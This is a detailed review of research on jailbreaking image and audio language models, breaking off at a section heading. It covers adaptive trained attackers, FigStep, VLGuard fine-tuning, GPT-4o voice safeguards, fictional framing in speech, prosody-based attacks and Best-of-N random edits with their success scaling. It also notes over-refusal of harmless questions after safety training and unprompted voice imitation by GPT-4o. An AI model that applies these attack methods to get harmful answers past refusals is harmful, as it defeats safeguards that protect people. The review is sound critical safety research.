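In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested whether results in English hold in another language. They used 363 harmful scenarios written by 26 experienced testers. Each scenario had a text version and a version with an image, and native speakers translated both into Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers for harm. The success rate is the share of ratings above "not at all harmful", a much lower bar than Wang and colleagues used.

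| Model | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |

Mistral's Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, but Alibaba's Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish. Role play and other verbal tricks worked less well in Spanish than in English, while harmful pictures with innocent captions worked better.

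Ford and colleagues conclude that verbal and visual attacks exploit separate weaknesses, and that safety training depends on English. The first conclusion fits the data, but their argument for the second is weak. If models had mainly learned to recognise verbal tricks in English, those tricks should work better in Spanish. The translated prompts may have been less persuasive. The two groups of raters may also have judged some kinds of content differently, since the change in ranking rules out only a uniform difference in strictness.

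An earlier study tested older models on the same scenarios in English. The table gives the English success rates for the older and newer model in each family.

| Models | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, then 4.5 | 7.0%, then 10.9% | 14.3%, then 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | 8.4%, then 18.6% | 30.1%, then 17.7% |
| Pixtral 12B, then Pixtral Large | 61.2%, then 45.5% | 63.6%, then 55.4% |
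| Qwen VL Plus, then Qwen Omni | 45.4%, then 31.9% | 31.9%, then 30.5% |

Ford and colleagues report that success rates fell in three of the four families. But they compare English results for the older models with an average over both languages for the newer ones. In English alone, the overall rate for OpenAI's models fell only slightly, from 19.2% to 18.1%. Attacks with images became more successful on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while text attacks became less successful. Some of these changes could come from differences between the raters in the two studies, so they justify further testing but don't prove that newer models are worse with images.

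### Recent success rates

The results below cover models from 2025 and early 2026. The last three rows come from *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Model | Attack | Attempts | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | All MMJailBench prompts | One | GPT-5, at least 4 out of 5 | 2.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All MMJailBench prompts | One | GPT-5, at least 4 out of 5 | 9.0% |
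| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | All MMJailBench prompts | One | GPT-5, at least 4 out of 5 | 30.5% |
| Ford and colleagues | GPT-5 | English scenarios with images | One | Nine people, any harm | 18.6% |
| Chen, Dawoud and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Collage | One | GPT-4o mini, StrongREJECT rules | 32% |
| Cui, Pang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | MM-SafetyBench pictures | One | A model, at least 4 out of 5 | 3.7% |
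| Cui, Pang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Trained attacker | Two rounds | A model, at least 4 out of 5 | 79.3% |
| Cui, Pang and colleagues | Seed 2.0 | Trained attacker | Two rounds | A model, at least 4 out of 5 | 83.0% |

GPT-5 looks much safer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Wang and colleagues' tests, but slightly less safe in Ford and colleagues'. GPT-5 judged its own answers in Wang and colleagues' tests, which might have helped its score. The two studies also used different prompts and thresholds for harm, so we can't tell from them which model is safer.

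Success rates differ most between fixed attacks and attacks that adapt. Cui, Pang and colleagues trained a model to write requests and image descriptions, improving it by using its failures against GPT-4o. Its attacks then succeeded on 82.0% of MM-SafetyBench's questions with GPT-4o, and did about as well on Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Seed without further training. (The paper's abstract gives rates up to about one point lower than its table.) The benchmark's own pictures succeeded only 10.1% of the time on GPT-4o. Developers can train a model to refuse a published picture format, but that gives limited protection against an attacker that keeps changing the format.

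FigStep's overall success rate on Seed 2.0 depends heavily on the mix of questions. It succeeded 22.5% of the time overall, but on less than 2% of questions about illegal activity, hate speech or fraud. Its rate was 63.4% for political lobbying and 38.3% for financial advice, where people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. The trained attacker doesn't depend on such questions, since on GPT-4o it succeeded on 93.9% of hate-speech questions and 94.8% of fraud questions.

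Published success rates for FigStep against GPT-4o range from 0%, reported by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, to 48%, reported by Gong and colleagues, who developed the attack. Gong and colleagues normally allowed five attempts, and GPT-4o complied with 28% of their questions even without the attack. Cui, Pang and colleagues report 14.4%, but their table lists identical figures for GPT-4o and Gemini in all 13 categories, so one row is probably a copying error.

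### Safety training with images

In tests by Gong and colleagues, and by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, filters that check incoming pictures missed many attacks. An alternative is to train the model to refuse. Three months after FigStep appeared, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues argued in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) that this required few resources.

VLGuard is a training set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 instructions and answers. Some images are harmful in themselves, such as hateful memes. Each harmless image comes with one acceptable instruction, which the model should follow, and one harmful instruction, which it should refuse. Training the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model on this set, together with 5,000 ordinary examples, took less than an hour on two graphics processors. After this training, the success rate of FigStep attacks on the model fell from 90.4% to zero.

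Training on an existing text-only safety dataset stopped LLaVA from complying with direct harmful requests in typed text, but FigStep still worked 87.0% of the time. Refusals learned from other pictures did carry over to FigStep's pictures. Because this comparison changed only the safety data, it is better evidence for Gong and colleagues' explanation than their plot of vectors.

Zong and colleagues also found a second cause. Learning to handle images had weakened the language model's existing refusals. Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of a set of unsafe typed questions, while the LLaVA model built on it failed to refuse 26.5%. Part of the reason was harmful material in LLaVA's training data, where an automatic classifier flagged 247 examples. Removing them and retraining lowered the rate only to 22.5%, so even training on apparently harmless data can weaken refusals.

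The extra safety training made LLaVA refuse more harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python program. Zong and colleagues tested this with 250 such questions. The original LLaVA answered 91.2% of them, but after training on VLGuard alone, it answered only 41.6%. Adding the 5,000 ordinary examples brought the rate back up to 80.8%.

Whether these refusals are acceptable depends on which model is the baseline. The retrained model refused more than twice as many harmless questions as the original LLaVA, but fewer than Vicuna, which answered only 74.0%. Its scores on ordinary image tasks did not get worse. In a small blind test, people showed no clear preference between the old and new models' answers to harmless requests. "Almost no cost" is a fair description of the effect on computing time and general ability, but it is less fair for users who ask one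 of the 48 questions.

The benefit also has limits. Zong and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, which doesn't measure how harmful the answer was. White-box attacks still made the retrained models more harmful, though they remained safer than the originals. Zong and colleagues presented the method as a first layer of protection, and the results with trained attackers support that modest description. When Cui, Pang and colleagues added four existing defences to GPT-4o, one at a time, their attacker still succeeded between 49% and 64% of the time.

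### The growth of the literature

*Unbridled Icarus* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, April 2024) listed 10 defences and 23 attacks on multimodal models, 11 of which were jailbreaks. It described research on the security of these models as "still in its infancy". A year later, *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared itself with four other surveys, three of which covered images.

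*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) analyses 88 works and gives full details for 65. Of those 65, 21 concern jailbreaks and other attacks on safety training, 58 involve images or video, and nine involve audio. Thirty-six of the 65 assume black-box access, compared with eight of the 23 attacks in Fan and colleagues' list.

The increase from 33 works to 88 is only a rough measure of growth. Jain and colleagues excluded papers without peer review, while Fan and colleagues included some, such as FigStep, that had not yet appeared at a conference. Judging by this difference alone, the real growth was probably larger. But the surveys also define their subject differently, so their counts don't give a reliable yearly rate.

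The number of benchmarks also grew. *From LLMs to MLLMs* described five multimodal test sets in June 2024. Wang and colleagues discuss five newer ones in 2026, including MMJ-Bench and *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), which both compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. Including MMJailBench itself, there are at least 11.

Research on this subject has gained a regular place at mainstream AI conferences. Carlini and colleagues' paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading conference, in 2023. Qi and colleagues first presented their optimised images at a workshop that year, then at the main AAAI conference in 2024. MM-SafetyBench and HADES appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, VLGuard at the International Conference on Machine Learning the same year, and FigStep at AAAI in 2025.

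### The influence of ChatGPT's image input

Research on jailbreaking models with images began before ChatGPT's image input launched in late September 2023. The first papers on optimised images had appeared in June, and their methods depended on open models released that spring. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench followed within about two months of the launch, though FigStep's main experiments also used open models. The dates alone can't show how much the launch sped up later work, because open models were improving and interest in jailbreaks of text chatbots was growing over the same months.

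Researchers have attacked GPT-4V, a widely used product, and have also used it to build defences. Gong and colleagues tested FigStep on it, and Zong and colleagues used it to write the instructions and answers in VLGuard.

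## The launch of GPT-4o's voice mode, 2024

ChatGPT's first voice mode, launched in September 2023, was a pipeline system, so its language model received spoken requests as text. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, an end-to-end voice model, which processed audio directly. Outsiders could not know whether refusals learned from text would hold for requests received as audio.

The first academic study of jailbreaks in GPT-4o's voice mode appeared on 29 May and reported an attack that worked 78% of the time. But it almost certainly tested the old voice pipeline, because OpenAI had not yet released the new voice mode. OpenAI published its own tests of the new system in August. The model's refusals carried over well to clear synthetic speech, but the company had seen noise and interruptions weaken its safety.

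### Release dates

According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), the old voice mode took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o averaged 0.32 seconds, about as fast as a person in conversation. OpenAI released the model on the day of the demonstration, but only with text and image input and text output. It said that audio brought new risks. It promised some paying users an early version of the new voice mode "in the coming weeks" and released it to them eleven weeks later.

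| Date (2024) | Step | Who could use the new voice mode |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Demonstration | OpenAI and its testers |
| 25 June | Postponement by a month | OpenAI and its testers |
| 30 July | Limited alpha | A small group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers |
| 24 September | Start of wide release | Plus and Team subscribers in most countries |
| 1 October | Public beta of the Realtime API | Paying developers, in their own applications |

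OpenAI said on 25 June 2024 that it was delaying voice mode, partly to improve the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content" and partly to prepare its computers for millions of users (9to5Google, *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed*, 2024). When the alpha began, OpenAI said on X that it would add people gradually and reach all Plus subscribers in the autumn (VentureBeat, *OpenAI opens limited access to ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode on mobile*).

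The September release left out the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*. A week later, on 1 October, OpenAI released the Realtime API, which lets developers build the model's speech into their own software, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces new multimodal processing, AI fine-tuning tools at DevDay* (2024). ChatGPT's voice mode kept a model of GPT-4o's generation until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-Live, which, according to Willison, used GPT-5.5 in the background at launch.

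### Public reaction

Most of the early reaction was about how the voice sounded. Fortune (2024) reported that the audio often cut out during the May demonstration, and that the model's flirtatious compliment on a researcher's outfit surprised the audience. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the single word "her", the title of a film in which Scarlett Johansson voices an AI assistant. Johansson then objected that Sky, the voice in the demonstration, sounded "eerily similar" to her own, and said she had turned down Altman's offers to become a voice of ChatGPT.

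OpenAI stopped using Sky on 19 May. *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives OpenAI's account of events. The company called for auditions in May 2023 and recorded five actors that June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson about the project in September 2023, two weeks before Sky's release in the old voice mode, and asked again three days before the GPT-4o demonstration. By this account, OpenAI had cast Sky's actor before it approached Johansson, though that doesn't establish how alike the two voices sound.

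The alpha offered four preset voices and blocked output in any other voice. MacRumors' *OpenAI Rolling Out More Natural Advanced Voice Mode for ChatGPT* (2024) described this as preventing the imitation of celebrities. The restriction makes it harder for a user to get the model to copy a famous voice, but it would not have prevented the dispute over Sky, which was one of OpenAI's preset voices.

Many people thought they already had the new voice mode. The ChatGPT app showed the label "4o" and had a headphone button that started a spoken conversation, but the button opened the old voice mode. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, wrote that the mistake was "not at all surprising", since most people don't distinguish a model from the features of an app that uses it.

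### Forbidden questions played to a phone

*Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu et al., 2024) measured how often ChatGPT's voice mode answered questions that OpenAI's rules prohibit. It used 30 questions, five each on illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and violations of privacy.

The team had to run the tests by hand because OpenAI offered no developer interface for voice. They turned each prompt into synthetic speech and played it from a laptop to a phone about ten centimetres away, in a quiet room. Two of the researchers then judged whether each response answered the forbidden question, and discussed the uncertain cases. The study included about 1,000 conversations over ten days.

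| What the laptop played | Success rate | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question by itself | 0.233 | 7 of 30 |
| The question with a known text jailbreak | 0.033 | 5 of 150 |
| The request inside a short piece of fiction | 0.778 | 70 of 90 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the published rates. The team tried five text jailbreaks and three fictional framings, each with all 30 questions.

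Shen and colleagues report in their abstract that fictional framing raised the success rate from 0.033 to 0.778. The lower figure is for text jailbreaks read aloud, which worked much less often than asking the questions directly. Compared with direct questions, the fictional framing made success a little over three times as likely. That increase is still large, and it measures the effect of the fiction better than the more than twentyfold increase in the abstract.

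The success rates also depend on what counts as a forbidden question. One of the 30 questions asked how to remove watermarks from copyrighted images. Another asked what kind of content promotes discrimination, which a teacher or moderator might want to know. The researchers recorded whether the model answered, but not how useful the answer would be to someone planning harm. In one published example, ChatGPT gave an outline for robbing a bank that would be familiar from heist films, then added a reminder to respect the law. In another, it refused a question about chemical weapons despite the fictional framing.

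### Why long jailbreaks failed in speech

The five text jailbreaks had been among the most effective in an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They were written to be typed, and averaged 422 words and 171 seconds when read aloud. Few people would talk to an assistant for nearly three minutes without a break, and ChatGPT sometimes interrupted the recording before it ended.

Unlike a text chatbot, a voice assistant has to detect when the user has finished speaking. ChatGPT sometimes mistook the pause between two sentences for the end of the user's turn. In one test, it responded to an opening sentence that proposed a game and missed the forbidden question that came later.

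Most of the text jailbreaks failed for another reason. ChatGPT gave a brief refusal even when the researchers replaced the forbidden question with a request to add one and one, so it was evidently reacting to the jailbreak's wording. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had an undisclosed safeguard against known jailbreaks. This would explain why forbidden questions succeeded less often with a jailbreak than without one. It also means that the 0.033 is weak evidence of how the voice mode would handle a jailbreak that OpenAI had not seen.

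The researchers did not report typing the same five jailbreaks into GPT-4o. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the jailbreaks' failure was due to speech and how much to OpenAI having already defended against old prompts.

### Why fiction worked

Shen and colleagues based their method on advice for writing stories. Each prompt gave the model an invented setting and a character to play, then presented the forbidden request as an event in the plot. The prompts averaged 25 words and took eight seconds to say, so they fitted easily into a normal conversation.

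Developers want a chatbot to help novelists write convincing criminals but refuse to help real ones. Fiction brings these goals into conflict because a request set in a story looks like a novelist's, although the answer may contain the same information as a direct reply. Shen and colleagues described the method as using persuasion on a model that communicates like a person, which is reasonable but doesn't explain why the safeguards failed.

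The team removed parts of the story one at a time from one of its three prompts to see which mattered. With the full story, the model answered 22 of the 30 questions. It answered 14 to 16 when the character or part of the setting was removed, and nine when given only the reworded request. Shen and colleagues concluded that all the elements were "indispensable". That overstates the result, since the reduced versions still got about twice as many answers as the plain questions.

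Some of the other findings rest on very few answers. A further writing technique raised the success rate for pornography from 0.4 to 0.6, a difference of one question in five. The evidence that the effect is not limited to English is firmer. In Chinese, the same prompt again got answers to 22 of 30 questions, compared with nine for the plain questions.

### The voice system in the study

The ChatGPT app's voice mode was still a pipeline even when the user selected GPT-4o, as Willison explained on 15 May. On 16 May OpenAI added a notice to the iPhone app that the new voice mode was still to come. Shen and colleagues described GPT-4o as an end-to-end model and wrongly assumed that the app used it that way. They associated the pipeline with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

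The alpha had not begun by late June, when OpenAI accidentally gave a few users access (Willison, 2024, *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview*). Shen and colleagues used ordinary paid accounts and published on 29 May, so their 1,000 conversations could not realistically have reached the end-to-end voice mode.

The team played the plain questions in neutral, female and male synthetic voices, and the success rate in each category was the same for all three. A pipeline would explain this, since three clear recordings of a sentence should produce the same transcript. This is only weak evidence for a pipeline, though, because OpenAI later reported that the end-to-end model's safety behaviour did not vary with the speaker's voice either.

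Because of this mistake, the study measured how well GPT-4o's text refusals held up when a speech recogniser transcribed the requests. It gives no evidence that taking in sound directly made GPT-4o easier to jailbreak, so it doesn't support the warning that the end-to-end model's voice mode had opened "a new attack surface". The team also did not report typing its fictional prompts into ChatGPT, so the study can't show that speaking them made any difference. Role play was already common in text jailbreaks, and the same stories might have worked just as well typed.

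The results are still useful as a test of the product people were using in May 2024, when a short spoken story often got round its refusals. The problem with pauses probably also applies to other voice assistants that treat a silence as the end of a turn. But the 0.778 doesn't measure the success rate against the voice mode OpenAI released that summer, which used a different system and came after further work on refusals.

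### The testers of the new voice mode

OpenAI described its preparations in the *GPT-4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, nine days after the alpha began. Between early March and late June, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, had looked for new risks in the model and tried to break its safeguards as OpenAI developed them.

| Phase | Testers | Input | What they tested |
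|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio and text | Early versions, one exchange at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images and text | Versions with early safeguards, in short and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images and text | Improved safeguards, in longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Audio and video | Near-final versions in the iPhone app, in real time |

The phases add up to 170 places, so some people probably took part in more than one. Only the last phase had testers use the app as a customer would. Testers in the earlier phases used an internal tool, which let them find problems sooner but could not reproduce a live conversation on a phone.

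OpenAI used the testers' findings to design quantitative tests and, in some cases, to generate training data. The testers' work shows what kinds of weakness OpenAI looked for, but OpenAI did not publish how often they succeeded in jailbreaking the model, so their success rate cannot be compared with Shen and colleagues'.

### Text tests converted to speech

To measure harmful content in GPT-4o's spoken answers, OpenAI reused questions it had written for text models. It converted them into speech with Voice Engine, its own voice generator, and played them to GPT-4o. An automatic classifier then judged a transcript of each answer. Using the same questions allowed OpenAI to compare GPT-4o's responses to spoken and typed requests directly.

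In the main part of the system card, GPT-4o scored 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio on avoiding unsafe answers, and 0.81 for text and 0.82 for audio on not refusing harmless requests. OpenAI concluded that refusals learned for text had carried over to speech.

However, the card's appendix gives different scores for what appears to be the same test: 0.99 for text and 1.0 for audio on safe answers, and 0.89 and 0.91 on harmless requests. The web version of the card, which has the same date, also uses these higher scores in its main table. OpenAI does not explain the difference in either version.

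The conclusion about speech holds for both sets of figures, because text and audio scores differ by at most two points in each. The discrepancy between the two sets matters more for judging how safe the voice mode was overall. A score of 0.93 means that about one spoken answer in 14 was unsafe, whereas 1.0, after rounding, means fewer than one in 200. OpenAI also didn't report the number of test questions, so it isn't clear whether a gap of one or two points is more than chance.

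The result differs from OpenAI's experience with images a year earlier, when refusals learned from text did not fully carry over to screenshots. Speech may be an easier case because a clearly spoken sentence contains the same words in the same order as a typed one. But the tests covered only requests whose harm lay in the words, so they could not show how the model would respond to a request that depended on tone of voice or background sound.

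The system card also gives no separate score for jailbreaks read aloud, although the GPT-4V card included a test of known jailbreaks presented as screenshots. A model can refuse nearly all direct requests and still comply with many of the same requests when they are framed as part of a story, as the old voice mode did in May.

### Filters for words and filters for voices

In addition to the model's refusals, OpenAI used a check similar to the one for words in images. The system transcribed both the user's speech and the model's answer, then ran the existing moderation classifier over the transcripts. It blocked answers in certain high-severity categories and any answer to a request that contained erotic or violent language.

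A transcript leaves out sounds that aren't words. In a footnote to the web version, OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions on erotic and violent speech were not designed for sounds such as moans, screams and gunshots. OpenAI had some evidence that GPT-4o refused to make sound effects more generally. But in June, one of the users who accidentally got access to an earlier version recorded it telling a ghost story with thunder in the background.

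An end-to-end model can also produce output that is forbidden because of the voice, even if the words are harmless. For example, a greeting can be used for fraud if it sounds like the victim's daughter. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use only its preset voices and added a classifier that compared the voice with the chosen preset while the model was speaking. The system stopped the output if they didn't match.

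This safeguard also had to catch accidental voice imitation. In one test recording, the model exclaimed "No!" and continued in a voice resembling the tester's. OpenAI linked some such cases to very short or inaudible messages, which can occur when a user coughs or uses hands-free mode while driving.

OpenAI reported that the classifier caught every "meaningful" departure from the preset voice in its internal tests. Among the conversations it flagged, about 4% of those in English and 5% of those in other languages were false alarms. These proportions could be higher in ordinary use if wrong voices were rarer there than in the tests. OpenAI accepted false alarms, which end harmless conversations, to keep the risk of imitation low. It did not define a meaningful departure or publish the size of the tests, so the perfect score is hard to generalise.

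Other training covered what the model could infer from a user's voice. The final version correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice 98% of the time, up from 83% for an early version. The model was also supposed to hedge when asked about traits that sound alone could plausibly reveal, such as accent, and refuse when asked about traits it could not, such as intelligence. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 60% to 84%.

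Testers also got the model to repeat false information and invent conspiracy theories, which some worried would be more convincing in an emotional voice than in text. OpenAI tested how well GPT-4o's voice could change political opinions in a study with more than 3,800 participants. The model's recordings had 78% of the immediate effect of recordings by people, and its live conversations had 65% of the effect of talking to a person. These results are somewhat reassuring about ordinary persuasion, but the study did not test the kinds of false claims that had worried some testers.

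### Noise, echoes and interruptions

OpenAI acknowledged that poor audio could make the model less safe. It had seen this with low-quality recordings, background noise and echoes, and had seen a similar effect when users interrupted the model, intentionally or not. OpenAI called the evidence "anecdotal" and published no rates. It listed the issue among the problems whose safeguards were new or still in development.

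The tests could not have settled how serious this was. OpenAI said its synthetic speech might not represent how people really talk, and that intonation, background noise and several people talking at once could change the model's behaviour. The conditions that seemed to weaken safety were largely missing from the tests that produced the scores of 0.93 and 1.0. Those scores apply to clear speech in a quiet place, and results might differ for a user in a moving car.

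OpenAI tested whether the speaker's voice affected what GPT-4o refused. It generated questions in three of its own system voices and in 27 other English voices based on people from many countries, and found no consistent difference in refusals. This is good evidence against a large effect of accent in English, but the tests included no other languages.

OpenAI named two further weaknesses in its method. Voice Engine could mispronounce material such as equations or code, which might cause a wrong answer. Because the classifier evaluated only transcripts of the model's answers, it could also miss an unwanted sound effect or a change of voice, so OpenAI used separate classifiers to look for these problems.

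Outside researchers could do little to check any of this during the summer, when only a small group had the new voice mode. The Realtime API made much larger tests practical. OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* listed launch prices of about six cents per minute of audio input and 24 cents per minute of output, so a thousand eight-second prompts with one-minute answers would have cost roughly $250. Researchers could also alter the audio before sending it, and later studies tested how tone and noise affect refusals.

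## Attacks on models that listen

An audio-language model takes in sound directly, so its answer can depend on things a transcript leaves out, such as whether the speaker is calm or panicking. A developer who checks only the transcript may miss the cause of a harmful answer. *ARENA* (2026) automates the search for cases in which the text is safe and the risk lies in the audio.

Many open models that accept audio input follow LLaVA's design but use an audio encoder, often taken from OpenAI's Whisper, instead of an image encoder. OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-4o works this way.

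An attacker can choose the words, change the manner of speaking, edit the recording (by speeding it up, for example), or add noise computed with a model's gradients. In a pipeline voice system, the last three methods matter only if they change the transcript.

### Harmful questions read aloud

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, tested whether models refuse spoken questions as reliably as typed ones. They converted 350 of FigStep's questions into synthetic speech, leaving out those seeking legal, financial or health advice. They put each question to each model five times and used Llama Guard to judge the answers. The table shows the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer.

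| Model | Typed question | Typed question, with a request for steps | Spoken question, with a typed request for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.7% | 44.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.0% | 28.5% | 56.7% |
| SALMONN, 7 billion parameters | 32.8% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| SALMONN, 13 billion | 45.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 69.14% is the average for spoken questions on the four open models. If each try is counted separately, the average is 51.4%.

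More than half of the difference between typed and spoken questions came from the request for detailed steps. Across the four open models, plain typed questions succeeded 29.7% of the time on average. Asking for steps raised this to 51.7%, and moving the question into the audio raised it further to 69.1%. When Yang and colleagues played the questions to Qwen2-Audio with no typed text, the success rate was 25.4%, only slightly above the 21.0% for typed questions.

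Audio training also weakened refusals of typed text. The language model inside both Qwen models gave harmful answers to 8.1% of the plain typed questions before audio training and about 20% afterwards. Zong and colleagues had found the same problem when LLaVA was trained to process images. The SALMONN models provide weaker evidence of this effect because they use Vicuna, which had little safety training to begin with.

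Even meaningless sound could affect whether a model refused. Adding a few seconds of silence or random noise to a typed question changed the attack success rate against Qwen-Audio by up to 32.6 percentage points.

Gemini refused nearly all the plain questions, which Yang and colleagues attributed partly to its safety filter. They then split 50 requests between text and audio so that neither part looked harmful by itself. A text-only version of this attack worked for 27.3% of the requests within five tries. Speaking the one harmful word raised the rate to 62.7%, and spelling it aloud raised the rate to 70.7%. The attack also needed a typed jailbreak prompt.

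### The same words in a different voice

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, kept the words fixed and changed the delivery. They generated 100 harmful requests as synthetic speech in six styles, and 95 requests remained after quality checks. Five styles used the same voice, but the commanding one needed a lower, male voice, so any difference in its results could partly come from the voice. Three automatic judges voted on whether each answer was harmful, and an answer also needed more than 50 tokens of substantive content to count.

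| Delivery | Harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 |
| Panicked | 38 |
| Angry | 35 |
| Fast | 32 |
| Commanding | 29 |
| Whispered | 28 |
| At least one of the six | 44 |

Each delivery had only one try per request, so the effect on Qwen2-Audio is large and hard to explain by chance. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on emotional wording. When Qian and Li added urgent, angry or authoritative words but kept the voice flat, only 11 requests succeeded.

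The evidence for other models is weaker. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%) in at least one of the six deliveries, compared with 1.5% for typed requests and 2.1% for neutral speech. But the controls had one try per request and the attack had six. If every try had a 2.1% chance of success regardless of delivery, six tries would succeed for up to

$$1-(1-0.021)^6 \approx 12.0\%$$

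of the requests. The true figure would be lower if the same few easy requests kept succeeding. The next table makes this calculation for each model, using the higher rate where the paper gives two controls.

| Model | Control, one try | Most that six such tries would give | Six deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% to 2.1% | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.3% to 3.4% | 18.7% | 21.2% |
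| SALMONN | 5.1% to 7.2% | 36.1% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 4.2% | 22.7% | 46.3% |

Only Qwen2-Audio exceeds the calculated limit by a wide margin. Delivery may well have mattered on the other three models, but the extra tries could explain most of the difference. Separate results for each delivery, like those for Qwen2-Audio, would show whether delivery mattered.

Qian and Li suggest that a model may treat a distressed voice as a sign of an emergency and try to help. This would fit the attack's success on 10 of 15 self-harm requests but only 4 of 14 hate-speech requests. However, fast speech worked nearly as well as panicked speech, and a fast speaker isn't necessarily in distress. Their other suggestion, that safety training includes little unusual speech, fits more of the results.

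### Thousands of random changes

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used a much cruder method. They made random changes to a harmful request, sent it to the model, and repeated this until they got a harmful answer or ran out of tries. For text, they scrambled letters and changed capitalization. For images, they varied the appearance and position of written words. For audio, they altered the speed, pitch and volume, and mixed in noise, music or other speech. They discovered the method while testing audio models, after many other approaches had failed.

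The study used 159 harmful requests, which people read aloud for the audio tests. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers checked every apparent success by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it contained relevant harmful information, even if the information was incomplete.

| Model | Text, 10,000 tries | Images, 7,200 tries | Audio, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
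| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | No audio input |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was most vulnerable to audio attacks, but GPT-4o was easier to jailbreak with text than with audio. The results don't support a general claim that audio is less safe than text.

The method doesn't find a sound that reliably disables refusals. A single type of edit raised the attack's success rate by at most about five percentage points on any audio model. None of 480 random combinations of edits worked for more than 4% of the requests on either Gemini model. Recordings that had already jailbroken Gemini 1.5 Flash worked only 15% of the time on average when the team sent them again.

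With 500 tries, edited recordings succeeded three times as often as unedited ones on GPT-4o and almost five times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so repetition alone doesn't explain the results. Hughes and colleagues think random edits make the model's answers more varied, which gives a rare harmful answer more chances to appear.

Changing the speaker's tone and accent raised attack success on the Gemini models by at most five points. Qian and Li found that delivery had a far larger effect on Qwen2-Audio, so sensitivity to the voice probably varies a lot between models.

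### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate followed a power law for many models and for all three kinds of input:

$$-\ln(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

ASR is the attack success rate written as a fraction, $N$ is the number of tries per request, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls.

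Claude 3.5 Sonnet's text results give a simple example. The attack succeeded for 41% of requests after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000:

$$-\ln(0.41) = 0.892, \qquad -\ln(0.78) = 0.248$$

Making 100 times as many tries divided the left side by about 3.59. Under a power law, each tenfold increase divides it by the same amount, which here is $\sqrt{3.59}$, or about 1.89. This corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.28. The law can then fill in the rate at 1,000 tries and extend it to 100,000:

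| Tries per request | $-\ln(\text{ASR})$ | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.892 | 41% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.471 | 62% (calculated) |
| 10,000 | 0.248 | 78% (measured) |
| 100,000 | 0.131 | 88% (calculated) |

Each row represents ten times as many tries as the one before, but the gain in success rate shrinks from 21 percentage points to 16 and then 10. If all requests were equally difficult, 41% success after 100 tries would imply more than 99% after 1,000. The actual rate rises more slowly because the easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones are harder.

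Without running every attempt, a developer can use the law to estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, or 2.5 points for audio alone. Their predictions tended to be too low for the most vulnerable models. The calculation for 100,000 tries goes beyond their data, and some requests might never succeed.

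The results also depend on what counts as harmful. Qian and Li tried the same attack about 7,000 times under stricter rules and measured a success rate of 13.2% on GPT-4o, compared with the original 71%. They attribute the difference to their judges and their requirement for a longer answer.

### Noise computed with gradients

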